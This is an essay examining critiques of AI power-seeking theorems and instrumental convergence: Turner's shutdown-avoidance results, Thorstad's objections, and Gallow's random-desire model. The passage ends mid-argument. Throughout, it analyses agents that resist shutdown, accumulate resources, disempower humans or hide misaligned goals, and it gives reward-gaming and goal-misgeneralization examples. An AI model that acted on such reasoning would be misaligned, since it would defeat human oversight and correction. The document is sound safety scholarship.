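# How critiques of AI power-seeking theorems are retold as refutations of AI risk

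## Instrumental convergence and the theorems the critics answer

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources or power. It is central to arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity, because it is a reason to expect harm even from a system that nobody designed to be hostile. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips would both achieve more if they kept running and had more computers. Since 2019 a small group of researchers has tried to formalise this idea. Their power-seeking theorems state that, in a specified model, most goals favour actions that keep more options open.

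Several philosophers have replied that the theorems, and the thesis behind them, support less than people often claim. Some summaries have turned this limited finding into the much larger claim that instrumental convergence is a myth or that someone has disproved the danger. Few of these summaries are well documented, so it is hard to tell how common the mistake is. Recognising it requires some familiarity with the thesis, the theorems, and two different ways an argument can fail.

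### Bostrom's thesis and its two parts

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that several instrumental values, if attained, would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He repeated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

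Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He argues that an agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. He also qualifies the list more than his readers tend to remember. A software agent that can copy itself may care little about any one copy. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to become cleverer, and one that arrives late among powerful competitors may find no resources left to take. He concludes in part that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would leave human interests alone, since in many situations it would have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats.

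The paper states its claim at different strengths. In the abstract, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue" similar intermediate goals. A few pages later, "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue them, and in the formal statement the phrase is "many intelligent agents". An objection to the version in the abstract does not necessarily apply to the formal statement.

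The formal statement contains two claims joined by the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.

Bostrom's bridge between them is intelligence: a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals, and to act accordingly. But noticing that something would be useful does not settle whether to go and get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he observes, and it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may pass up a means that serves one of them. (A third and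 stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, concerns agents that would pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded. It is the real target of his critique.)

The split also matters because writers use "instrumental convergence" to mean different things. Thorstad cites several recent papers that define it as Goal Realization alone. So "philosophers doubt instrumental convergence" could mean that they doubt power is useful for most goals, which hardly anyone does, or that they doubt AI systems will seek power.

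### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference publication 2021) was meant to settle a dispute. Some researchers thought that intelligent machines would have incentives to seek power, while others thought this fear came from picturing machines as people. According to the paper, the structure of the environment can create this incentive even without human-like drives.

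Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard tool in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). It has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and actions, which move the agent between states, sometimes with some randomness. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is a complete configuration of the board and an action is a direction of travel. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function assigns each state a number that represents how good it is for the agent. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Given a reward function and a discount rate, a policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

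Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function. For instance, they keep Pac-Man's maze and ghosts but discard its score. Then they ask which first moves are optimal for most of the reward functions that could replace it.

"Most" needs a definition, since there are infinitely many reward functions. The theorems use one based on reassigning a reward function's numbers to the states in every possible order. An action is optimal for most reward functions, in this sense, if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action over the alternative as favour the alternative over it. Roughly, the central results are that if the options open after one action contain a copy of the options open after another, the first action is favoured by at least as many rearrangements as the second. A "copy" means that swapping the labels of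 some states turns the smaller set of options into part of the larger one.

One version holds for every discount rate but requires an exact match between the two parts of the environment, including the routes through them, and the paper describes such symmetries as hard to satisfy. The other version concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the final state matters (or the final loop, if the agent keeps circling), so the match has to hold only between sets of final outcomes. The argument about shutdown uses this second version. Modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, and a single terminal state is a small set of outcomes compared with everything else the agent could end up doing.

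The paper also gives "power" a formal meaning. The power of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose one of three other states to stay in forever has power 3/4, the expected value of the best of three draws.

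The best next move is usually, but not always, the one that gives the most power in this sense. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an early follow-up post that corrected a stronger reading of the theorem, gives an example. Someone can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and leaves college open afterwards. Trade school gives more power because all three careers remain possible. Yet if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is right two times in three, because going to trade school first takes longer. Turner and colleagues prove the general point in an appendix and remark that it is wrong to think that optimal policies seek power by definition.

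### Four final states and 24 arrangements

In the smallest useful example, an agent can accept shutdown or stay on. If it accepts shutdown, it enters the state Off and stays there forever. If it stays on, it can choose one of three rooms, A, B or C, and remain there forever. The agent's objective is its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the four final states matter, not the time it takes to reach them.

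Four different rewards, say 0, 1, 5 and 10, can be placed on the four final states, one on each, in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The agent heads for the state with the 10. If the 10 is on Off, the other three rewards can be placed on the rooms in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so shutdown is best in 6 arrangements. In the remaining 18, the 10 is on one of the rooms, and staying on is best.

This count illustrates the proof technique. If an arrangement favours shutdown, with 10 on Off and 5 on room A, swapping those two numbers produces one that favours staying on. Every arrangement that favours shutdown has such a partner, and no two share the same one, so arrangements that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. That single swap yields the original paper's guarantee of "at least half". Because the agent has three rooms, there are three possible swaps, so each of the 6 shutdown arrangements has three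 partners of its own, which accounts for all 18 of the others. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened the theorem along these lines in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. For a toy environment from the earlier paper, they show that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function, the same ratio as 18 in 24. The share rises with more rooms. If staying on led to 999,999 final states, shutdown would be best in one arrangement in a million, and they suggest that the figure for immediate death in Pac-Man may be of that order.

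The count depends only on which option is best, not on how much better it is. An arrangement that assigns 10 to room A and 9.99 to Off is counted the same as one that assigns 10 to room A and 0 to Off. In the first case, a tiny penalty for resisting shutdown would reverse the agent's choice.

### What the count leaves out

Reading 18 in 24 as a 75 per cent chance that an AI system would resist shutdown requires assuming that the process which gives the system its goals is equally likely to produce each of the 24 arrangements, and the mathematics doesn't establish this. If training put the highest reward on Off nine times in ten, the chance of resistance in this model would be 10 per cent, though the count would still be 18 to 6. Training could equally raise the chance above 75 per cent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice,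 and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They think that an arbitrary reward function deserves suspicion when nothing else is known, and that even a careful designer may find it hard to avoid the bad arrangements. Both opinions are reasonable, but neither is part of the theorem.

The agent in the model is also optimal. This assumption closes the gap between Bostrom's two claims. An agent that always takes the best action for its one reward function will pursue whatever means help, so Goal Pursuit follows at once from Goal Realization. Real systems learn imperfect policies and often cannot see the whole state of their surroundings. The paper gives the example of a lottery. Some policy has you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win, since you have no way of finding that policy. Turner and his coauthors expect their main conclusions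 to carry over to less than optimal agents, and in 2021 Turner told the podcast AXRP that he had made headway on showing this. He also said in the interview that the paper by itself should not be "a significant update for real world AI risk".

Filan, the podcast's host, asked what happens if Pac-Man always ends on the same "game over" screen, whatever the player did before. Turner agreed that the result about average reward would then no longer hold, because with only one final screen there is no larger set of outcomes to preserve, and so no general tendency to stay alive. He thought a similar result could be recovered for agents that discount the future slightly. Still, whether the theorem implies shutdown-avoidance depends on how many separate final states the modeller includes on each side of the choice, and Thorstad bases one of his objections on this.

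Finally, there are no people in the example. Rooms A, B and C could represent ways of taking over the world or ways of watering a garden. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower anyone else. They close by cautioning that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power. Presenting the theorem as such a proof oversells it, and critics who point this out are partly repeating what Turner and colleagues wrote.

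### Undercutting and rebutting

What someone should conclude from these shortcomings in the theorem depends on the distinction between rebutting an argument and undercutting it, which the philosopher John Pollock illustrates with swans in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and concluded that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His testimony rebuts your argument because it is a reason to think your conclusion false. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the argument from Herbert's testimony because it is a reason to stop relying on him. But Simon has told you nothing about the colour of swans, so Herbert may still be right by accident.

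Undercutting an argument means showing that it fails to support its conclusion, which leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Rebutting means giving reasons to think the conclusion is false. After hearing from Simon, you should return to whatever your other evidence supported before you heard from Herbert, but you have gained no new evidence that all swans are white. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* also describes defeaters that only weaken a belief's justification, as well as ones that remove it entirely.

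If a critic shows that counting rearrangements reveals little about the goals that training produces, that undercuts the argument from the theorem to the behaviour of real AI systems. Rebutting the conclusion that these systems would seek power would take different evidence, such as a demonstration that training reliably yields systems that accept shutdown, or a proof that disempowering people would hinder most of the goals such systems are likely to have. Undercutting the theorem also doesn't affect Bostrom's informal argument, which he published seven years before Turner and colleagues first posted their theorem and which doesn't use their mathematics.

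## What Thorstad's critique concludes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has written two versions of his critique. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a 2024 working paper, examines only the theorems. In the June 2026 version, Thorstad also challenges an informal argument that people might fall back on if the theorems failed, and he draws conclusions about public policy.

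Both versions respond to an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In outline, the argument is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents, whose goals are acceptable to people, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways. This will scale up until humanity has lost all its power, which will be an existential catastrophe.

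Thorstad notes that a critic could attack almost any of these steps, for instance by doubting that such agents are feasible or that a future without humanity would be bad. He leaves those objections aside and focuses on instrumental convergence, which people use to support the claims that alignment is difficult and that misaligned agents will seek power.

### From wages to world domination

Thorstad extends his bank-robbery example to separate Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from the two weaker claims. He pursues money to a degree, since he hopes for a monthly salary, but few people would rob a bank for it, and far fewer want permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most of us find the idea unappealing, not just because we expect to fail.

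Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim about AI that corresponds to world domination. Defending it requires showing that a wide range of agents would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to gain power. Thorstad says that such a strong claim needs a similarly strong argument.

The distinction is sound, and Thorstad's example is enough to show that the step from "useful" to "pursued at any cost" needs an argument, which is all he uses it for. But the example tells us little about machines. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he cares about other things, and people disagree about whether AI systems will care about comparable things.

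A defender might also ask whether the argument needs a claim this strong. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns what a wide range of agents would probably do, while Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power. If one very capable system could do the damage, a weaker claim would be enough. But the defender could then no longer rely on nearly any goal leading to power-seeking, and would have to explain which systems are dangerous and why. Defenders usually answer that the misaligned systems are the dangerous ones.

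### The argument from misalignment

In Thorstad's reconstruction, this argument has two premises. The first is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain means to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Together, these premises imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

He objects that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea counts as misaligned because its goal is undesirable, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument works only if agents have much worse defects. They might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that harm. He asks why we should expect defects of this size.

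Defenders point to two ways training can go wrong. First, designers may reward a proxy for what they want. In one experiment, an agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, the agent may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Both failures may be hard to detect, particularly if a misaligned system has reasons to hide its goals.

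Thorstad accepts that such things happen, but he denies that they show misalignment will become catastrophic. His reason is that the examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people mean and value. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, a scenario that comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

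GPT-4o's answer shows very little about advanced agents. The model was answering a question about a hypothetical case, not pursuing a goal over many steps with access to a laboratory. Thorstad also described the terrible plan himself, which made it easy to reject, while the worry in Russell's story is about a system that finds such a plan on its own. A system with dangerous goals would also have good reason to give the same reassuring answer. Thorstad makes this point when he discusses detection, so he can hardly treat the answer as strong evidence of good goals. He also says GPT-4o is "far from the best model", and it was about two years old when his paper appeared.

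In the 2024 paper, Thorstad distinguished knowing what is right from being moved by it. He wrote that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, and that whether a superintelligent agent would act on them is a separate question. His exchange with GPT-4o bears mainly on whether AI systems can reproduce those judgments.

In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about collecting keys without opening chests. It replied that this would be counterproductive, since the game gives points for opened chests. But an agent that had come to value keys for their own sake would not find collecting them counterproductive, however well it understood the scoring. Goal misgeneralization is a failure to acquire the intended goal, and a system can fail in this way even if it can describe that goal perfectly.

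The exchange counts against one version of the worry, in which a machine follows the exact wording of an instruction because it understands nothing more. Russell's cancer story is easy to read that way, and Thorstad is right that nobody should assume a superintelligent agent would understand so little.

He also claims that misgeneralization becomes rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, much as it does in humans. That may be right, but it is an empirical claim, and he offers no measurements. He adds that no known case comes close to the degree of misgeneralization the argument requires, but it is unclear how reassuring this is. An agent that cares only about keys already gives no weight to human welfare, and it is harmless because it can't do much. Thorstad's best answer is that such an agent is also too simple to understand what it is ignoring,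 which again raises the issue of the gap between understanding and motivation.

Thorstad grants that there is more to say about the argument, and hopes only to have illustrated why its opponents remain unconvinced.

### What changed between the two papers

The 2024 paper raised five challenges to power-seeking theorems:

- Premise shifting: the theorems establish something other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.
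- The wise fool problem: they treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning.
- Designer neutrality: they assume almost nothing about the people who will design the agents.
- Threat durability: some of the dangers they identify have easy technical fixes.
- Amorality: the agents in them lack moral understanding or motivation.

In 2026, Thorstad keeps the premise shifting and threat durability challenges under the same names. He moves much of what he had said about designers and morality into a new challenge, the "motivational inertness of involution". The wise fool problem no longer has its own heading, but he repeats the idea behind it in his reply to the argument from misalignment.

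In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also criticised a model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. In their model, an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe. If it doesn't care what happens in a region, it strips that region of resources whenever doing so brings a net gain. If it cares up to some limit, it strips the region once the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. Thorstad found this plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he wrote that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He added that Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave no reason to expect an agent to care little about the region where humans live, and that designers could easily make it care a lot.

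They could in the model, because the weight is a single number that someone types in. A system that learns from data has no such number, and much of alignment research is about finding a way to get the same effect. So this objection was weaker than it looked. Thorstad left the discussion out of the 2026 paper, though he offers a longer version on request in a footnote. His formal criticism now focuses on the theorem by Turner and colleagues, but he expects many of his remarks to apply to its successors.

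### Premise shifting

The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks its most natural use is to support a premise he calls Shutdown Avoidance: an agent whose goals, if achieved, would permanently disempower humanity will probably resist being shut down. This premise would answer the objection that we could always switch off a dangerous system. But it assumes that the agent has dangerous goals, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to establish.

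This reading is narrower than the theorem. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function, without assuming that agents have dangerous goals. If their result carried over to real systems, agents with otherwise harmless goals would also have a reason to resist shutdown. Because people control the off switch, that would connect the theorem to human disempowerment.

Thorstad acknowledges that the argument would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents thought they had to disempower humanity completely to prevent shutdown. A defender could argue that this is necessary because people with any power left might always use it against the agent. But perhaps an agent could protect itself more easily, by hiding copies of itself or becoming too useful to turn off. The model has no people in it, so the mathematics can't show which of these an agent would choose.

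Turner and colleagues fill this gap with their conjecture about resources. Thorstad considers two ways to support it. One is to argue that an agent can keep more options open by taking more resources and by stopping humans from using theirs to close options off. He replies that removing humans might itself close off options, a point he takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, and that an agent may value its options but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

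The other way relies on the word "power", which in the theorem means roughly the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent could seek such power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In 2024, Thorstad compared this meaning with three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes: AI systems gaining illegitimate power over people, people losing the ability to build flourishing lives, and people losing their influence over civilisation's key decisions. He concluded that the theorem does not clearly imply any of them.

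I think premise shifting is the most secure of the three challenges, but Turner and colleagues would also find it the easiest to accept, since they had pointed out the gap themselves. A defender can accept it too and look for a better formal account. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, for example, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but adds that this truth may be of limited use for prediction.

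### Dreamland

Thorstad's challenge about threat durability starts from a small environment in the paper by Turner and colleagues. An agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room offers several states and shutdown offers only one, so most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering a room.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that most rearrangements favour Dreamland over each room, or at least that as many favour Dreamland as favour the room.

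The earlier example with three rooms, where a quarter of the arrangements favoured shutdown, illustrates the effect. If we replace Off with nine dream states, there are twelve final states, nine of them in Dreamland. The highest of twelve different rewards then falls in Dreamland in three-quarters of the arrangements, so those arrangements favour going there. Adding these states has not made the agent any safer in the ordinary sense.

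Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers could remove the threat simply by teaching their agents about Dreamland. They could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has sympathy for this answer, but to give it, they would have to give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

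Turner answers a similar objection in *MDPs are not subjective*, a post on his website (MDP stands for Markov decision process). Some people had suggested to him that a single "game over" state might be a million states that look alike to us, in which case the results would depend on how someone chose to draw the model. He replies that the modeller can't choose the number of states, because it is fixed by the task and by how the system encodes its observations and actions. He says that "the red ghost in Pac-Man corresponds to 5 googolplex final states" is a testable claim about the encoding, and that it is false. He agrees that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

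This answers the charge that the count is arbitrary. It is a weaker reply to Thorstad, who imagines designers actually building the extra states. Turner accepts the mathematical half of the dilemma in his post, agreeing that the tendency reverses if there are enough distinct final states on the shutdown side.

A defender has a much better reply on whether Dreamland would work as a safety measure. An agent that wants to count sheep for as long as possible needs a computer that keeps running, and people might turn that computer off. So, like Bostrom's calculator of pi, it would have reasons to secure resources and remove threats. Dreamland is safe in the model because Thorstad stipulates that nothing inside it affects the outside. Designers of a real system would have to achieve that isolation, which is at least as hard as the problem they started with. So I doubt that Dreamland shows the threat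 is easy to fix.

The Dreamland example does succeed as an objection to counting states. A defender could try to explain why extra dream states shouldn't matter while extra states of the outside world should. Perhaps training will produce goals that concern things like money, finished work or scientific results, which vary a great deal in the outside world and hardly at all in Dreamland. This seems reasonable to me, but it is an argument about what goals AI systems will have. It no longer relies on the number of states, so the theorem doesn't support it.

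### The reward vector and the old lady

An involution is a rearrangement that only swaps pairs and leaves everything else in place. Thorstad's last challenge asks what such rearrangements have to do with an agent's behaviour. He imagines an agent in the same environment that values its eight states at

$$(3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1).$$

The first number is for shutdown, the second for the starting state, the next three for the left room, and the last three for the right room. This agent shuts itself down, since nothing else is worth 3. If we swap the 3 with the last number, we get (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), and the agent goes right. If we instead swap the 3 with the first 2, we get (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1), and the agent goes left.

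It is possible to count all the rearrangements of this vector, of which there are 1,680. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or about 19 per cent. (The definition of "most" that Turner and colleagues use counts all rearrangements, not only involutions, so Thorstad's name for the challenge is slightly off. His point doesn't depend on it.)

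According to Thorstad, we learn almost nothing from this about the agent with the original values, because the other 1,679 vectors play no part in its decision. He supposes that the count must instead be about luck. With slightly different training, the agent could easily have had one of the other vectors, so if we train many agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

He rejects this with an analogy. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been that person, even with different parents and a different upbringing. With blackmail added at −150 and murder at −500, helping is best in only 6 of the 24 arrangements of the four values, the same share as shutdown in the three-room example. But he is no more likely to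 commit a crime than he was before these options were added.

This is a convincing objection to reading the count as a probability, since a long list of crimes someone could commit is not evidence that they tend to commit crimes.

But the analogy also relies heavily on what we know about humans. We know from experience that people rarely prefer murder to helping. Evolution and upbringing have made that preference rare, and the dispute is over whether training will do the same for powerful AI systems. Thorstad may be right that a superintelligent agent could reliably conclude, even with imperfect moral learning and imperfect data, that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity, but an agent can reach that conclusion without caring about it.

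A defender's best reply comes from Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up paper, which Thorstad discussed in 2024. They speculate that different settings of the reward during training would give an agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If they were right, rearranging the reward would correspond to something that could happen in training, not just a mathematical exercise, and most settings might produce agents that seek power. Thorstad answered that this conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and needs a detailed argument of its own. I agree, although the conjecture does make clear what that argument would have to establish. Even then, designers don't choose settings at random, so one would still need to know how often they choose one that produces a power-seeking agent.

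### How strong the conclusion is

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad concluded that it would be a mistake to treat current theorems as strong direct support for the argument from power-seeking, but suggested that better theorems or less formal arguments might support it. In 2026, he extended the criticism to an informal argument and was similarly careful in stating the result. He wrote that the leading formulations he discussed represent "many, though perhaps not all" arguments of their kind, and concluded that, "at the very least", they do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

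Thorstad's critique undercuts the opposing arguments, although some passages lean towards rebutting their conclusion. These passages claim that misgeneralization narrows as capability grows, and that a superintelligent agent could reliably see why shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. If established, these claims would be reasons to expect safer behaviour, but Thorstad uses them only to show that the opposing arguments are incomplete.

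Thorstad also says how arguments from power-seeking could be improved. He thinks people have tried to get too much from too few assumptions, and that they need to say more about how AI systems work, how they learn and what environments they train in. He writes that spelling out these assumptions "should clarify and deepen the argument from power-seeking", which suggests he does not think he has refuted it.

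Thorstad argues that so much policy concern about existential risk from AI ought to rest on a correspondingly strong argument. As examples of that concern, he mentions the international summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, over $600 million in funding for the Future of Life Institute, and the California legislature's passage of SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at existential risks from AI. He describes the argument from power-seeking as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI, and adds that the other, which concerns rapid self-improvement, has also faced challenges, citing his own paper on it. He concludes that it has become more urgent to find support that matches the level of policy interest, but he doesn't recommend abandoning the policies.

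Besides offering friendly advice to people who worry about AI, Thorstad questions how much priority AI risk should receive, and summaries that say so are accurate. He discusses longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century, so doubts about that risk weaken part of their case. He writes that such doubts may make it relatively more attractive to work on other causes, and he names poverty, global health and climate change.

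## What Gallow, Sharadin, Southan and colleagues, and Tarsney conclude

Thorstad argues that nobody has yet given a good enough reason to expect catastrophic power-seeking from AI agents. In four papers from 2024 and 2025, other philosophers examine the thesis behind that expectation and disagree about which parts of it fail. These philosophers take the subject seriously. Gallow and Sharadin, for instance, worked on their papers as philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

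### Gallow and the agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants Bostrom two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires. The second is that, unless someone designs those desires carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow thinks both assumptions are open to doubt, since a system trained for some task might end up just wanting to do that task. He then asks whether, given these assumptions, rationality alone would make any of Sia's choices predictable.

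His test for a convergent means is whether Sia would choose it from a menu of $n$ options with a probability above $1/n$. This is a low bar. With ten options, an act that she chose 11 per cent of the time would pass. (Gallow sometimes calls this "better than even odds", which a hurried reader could take to mean more than 50 per cent.)

The test concerns Goal Pursuit, not Goal Realization. Gallow draws the same distinction under different names, since something useful may have too many drawbacks to be worth pursuing. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources with far fewer drawbacks. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about Sia's desires. That reply is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent would also fail less often, whatever it wanted, and Gallow counts the probability of failure among the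 things that matter.

In his model, a "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, and $D(W)$ is how well world $W$ would satisfy Sia's desires. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(A)=\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W)$$

Here $P_A(W)$ is how likely Sia thinks world $W$ is, supposing she performs act $A$. Gallow assumes that worlds are detailed enough to include which act she chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He calls decisions modeled this way "grand world" decisions. The assumption lets Sia care about her acts as well as their results. For example, if she is calculating digits of pi, she may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to disempower humanity.

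According to Gallow's Proposition 1, if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one of them and infinitely many favour the other. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Gallow says plainly that the proposition puts no pressure on the thesis, which is about what agents are likely to do. Infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a million and infinitely many are not, but that doesn't make the two kinds equally common. Taken out of context, the proposition looks like a refutation because it implies that for any power-seeking act, infinitely many goals count against it.

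To assess likelihood, Gallow has to define a random desire, which he does with three assumptions. On average, Sia likes every world equally. Her liking for a world is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. And how much she likes some worlds is independent of how much she likes the others. These assumptions imply his Proposition 3, that for any two acts in a one-off decision, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first. No act in such a decision can therefore have more than a 50 per cent chance of being her favourite, because it must beat every rival and it beats any given rival only half the time.

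With three or more options, though, some acts can be more likely than others to be best, and Gallow finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, and each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. The average of two random values tends to be closer to the middle than a single random value, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. The bias is small. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent.

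Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them gets her whichever of two worlds she likes better, while changing them gets her one particular world. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires, and that the probability is two-thirds if the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution.

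The same reasoning produces a bias towards keeping later choices open, and this bias can be large. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day nine times in ten. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found.

Gallow denies that a bias towards having more later choices amounts to a bias towards survival. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. All else equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. The example shows that the option with more later choices can also be the more dangerous one, but it relies on the safe option ending all her choices. Outside such games, staying alive usually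 brings more choices than dying.

### How much of the thesis Gallow rejects

Goal preservation is the only one of Bostrom's five means that passes Gallow's test. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer.

He also doubts that we can infer much about human extinction from the three biases. Removing people might even leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on us all the time. A bias can also make an outcome more likely while leaving it unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

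Gallow states his overall verdict more cautiously in the abstract than in the discussion. In the abstract, he does "not find" biases towards the other items on the list, and he says the biases he does find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is likely. In the discussion, he writes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". He calls it mostly false because, for most items on the list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not.

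That reason doesn't support "mostly false". Bostrom claimed that these means are useful in a wide range of situations, which allows for exceptions. To refute him, Gallow would have to show that exceptions are common among the decisions a superintelligence would face, and he says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions. His results undercut the inference from ignorance about an agent's goals to predictions about its behaviour, but they don't establish that agents won't seek resources.

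Readers raised a related objection when Gallow posted an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, for comment. One commenter pointed out that in a decision with many steps, Proposition 3 compares complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence concerns how plans begin. Any two plans can be equally likely to beat each other even though nearly all the best plans start with "improve technology". In the game with ten prizes, for example, Sia is equally likely to favour any of the ten plans, but nine of them start with waiting.

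Gallow said in reply to an earlier version of the objection that two biases would oppose each other. There are more plans that begin by gaining power, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a case meant to exclude both effects. In this case, everything is predictable, and better technology makes each action change the world ten times as much without adding to the number of actions.

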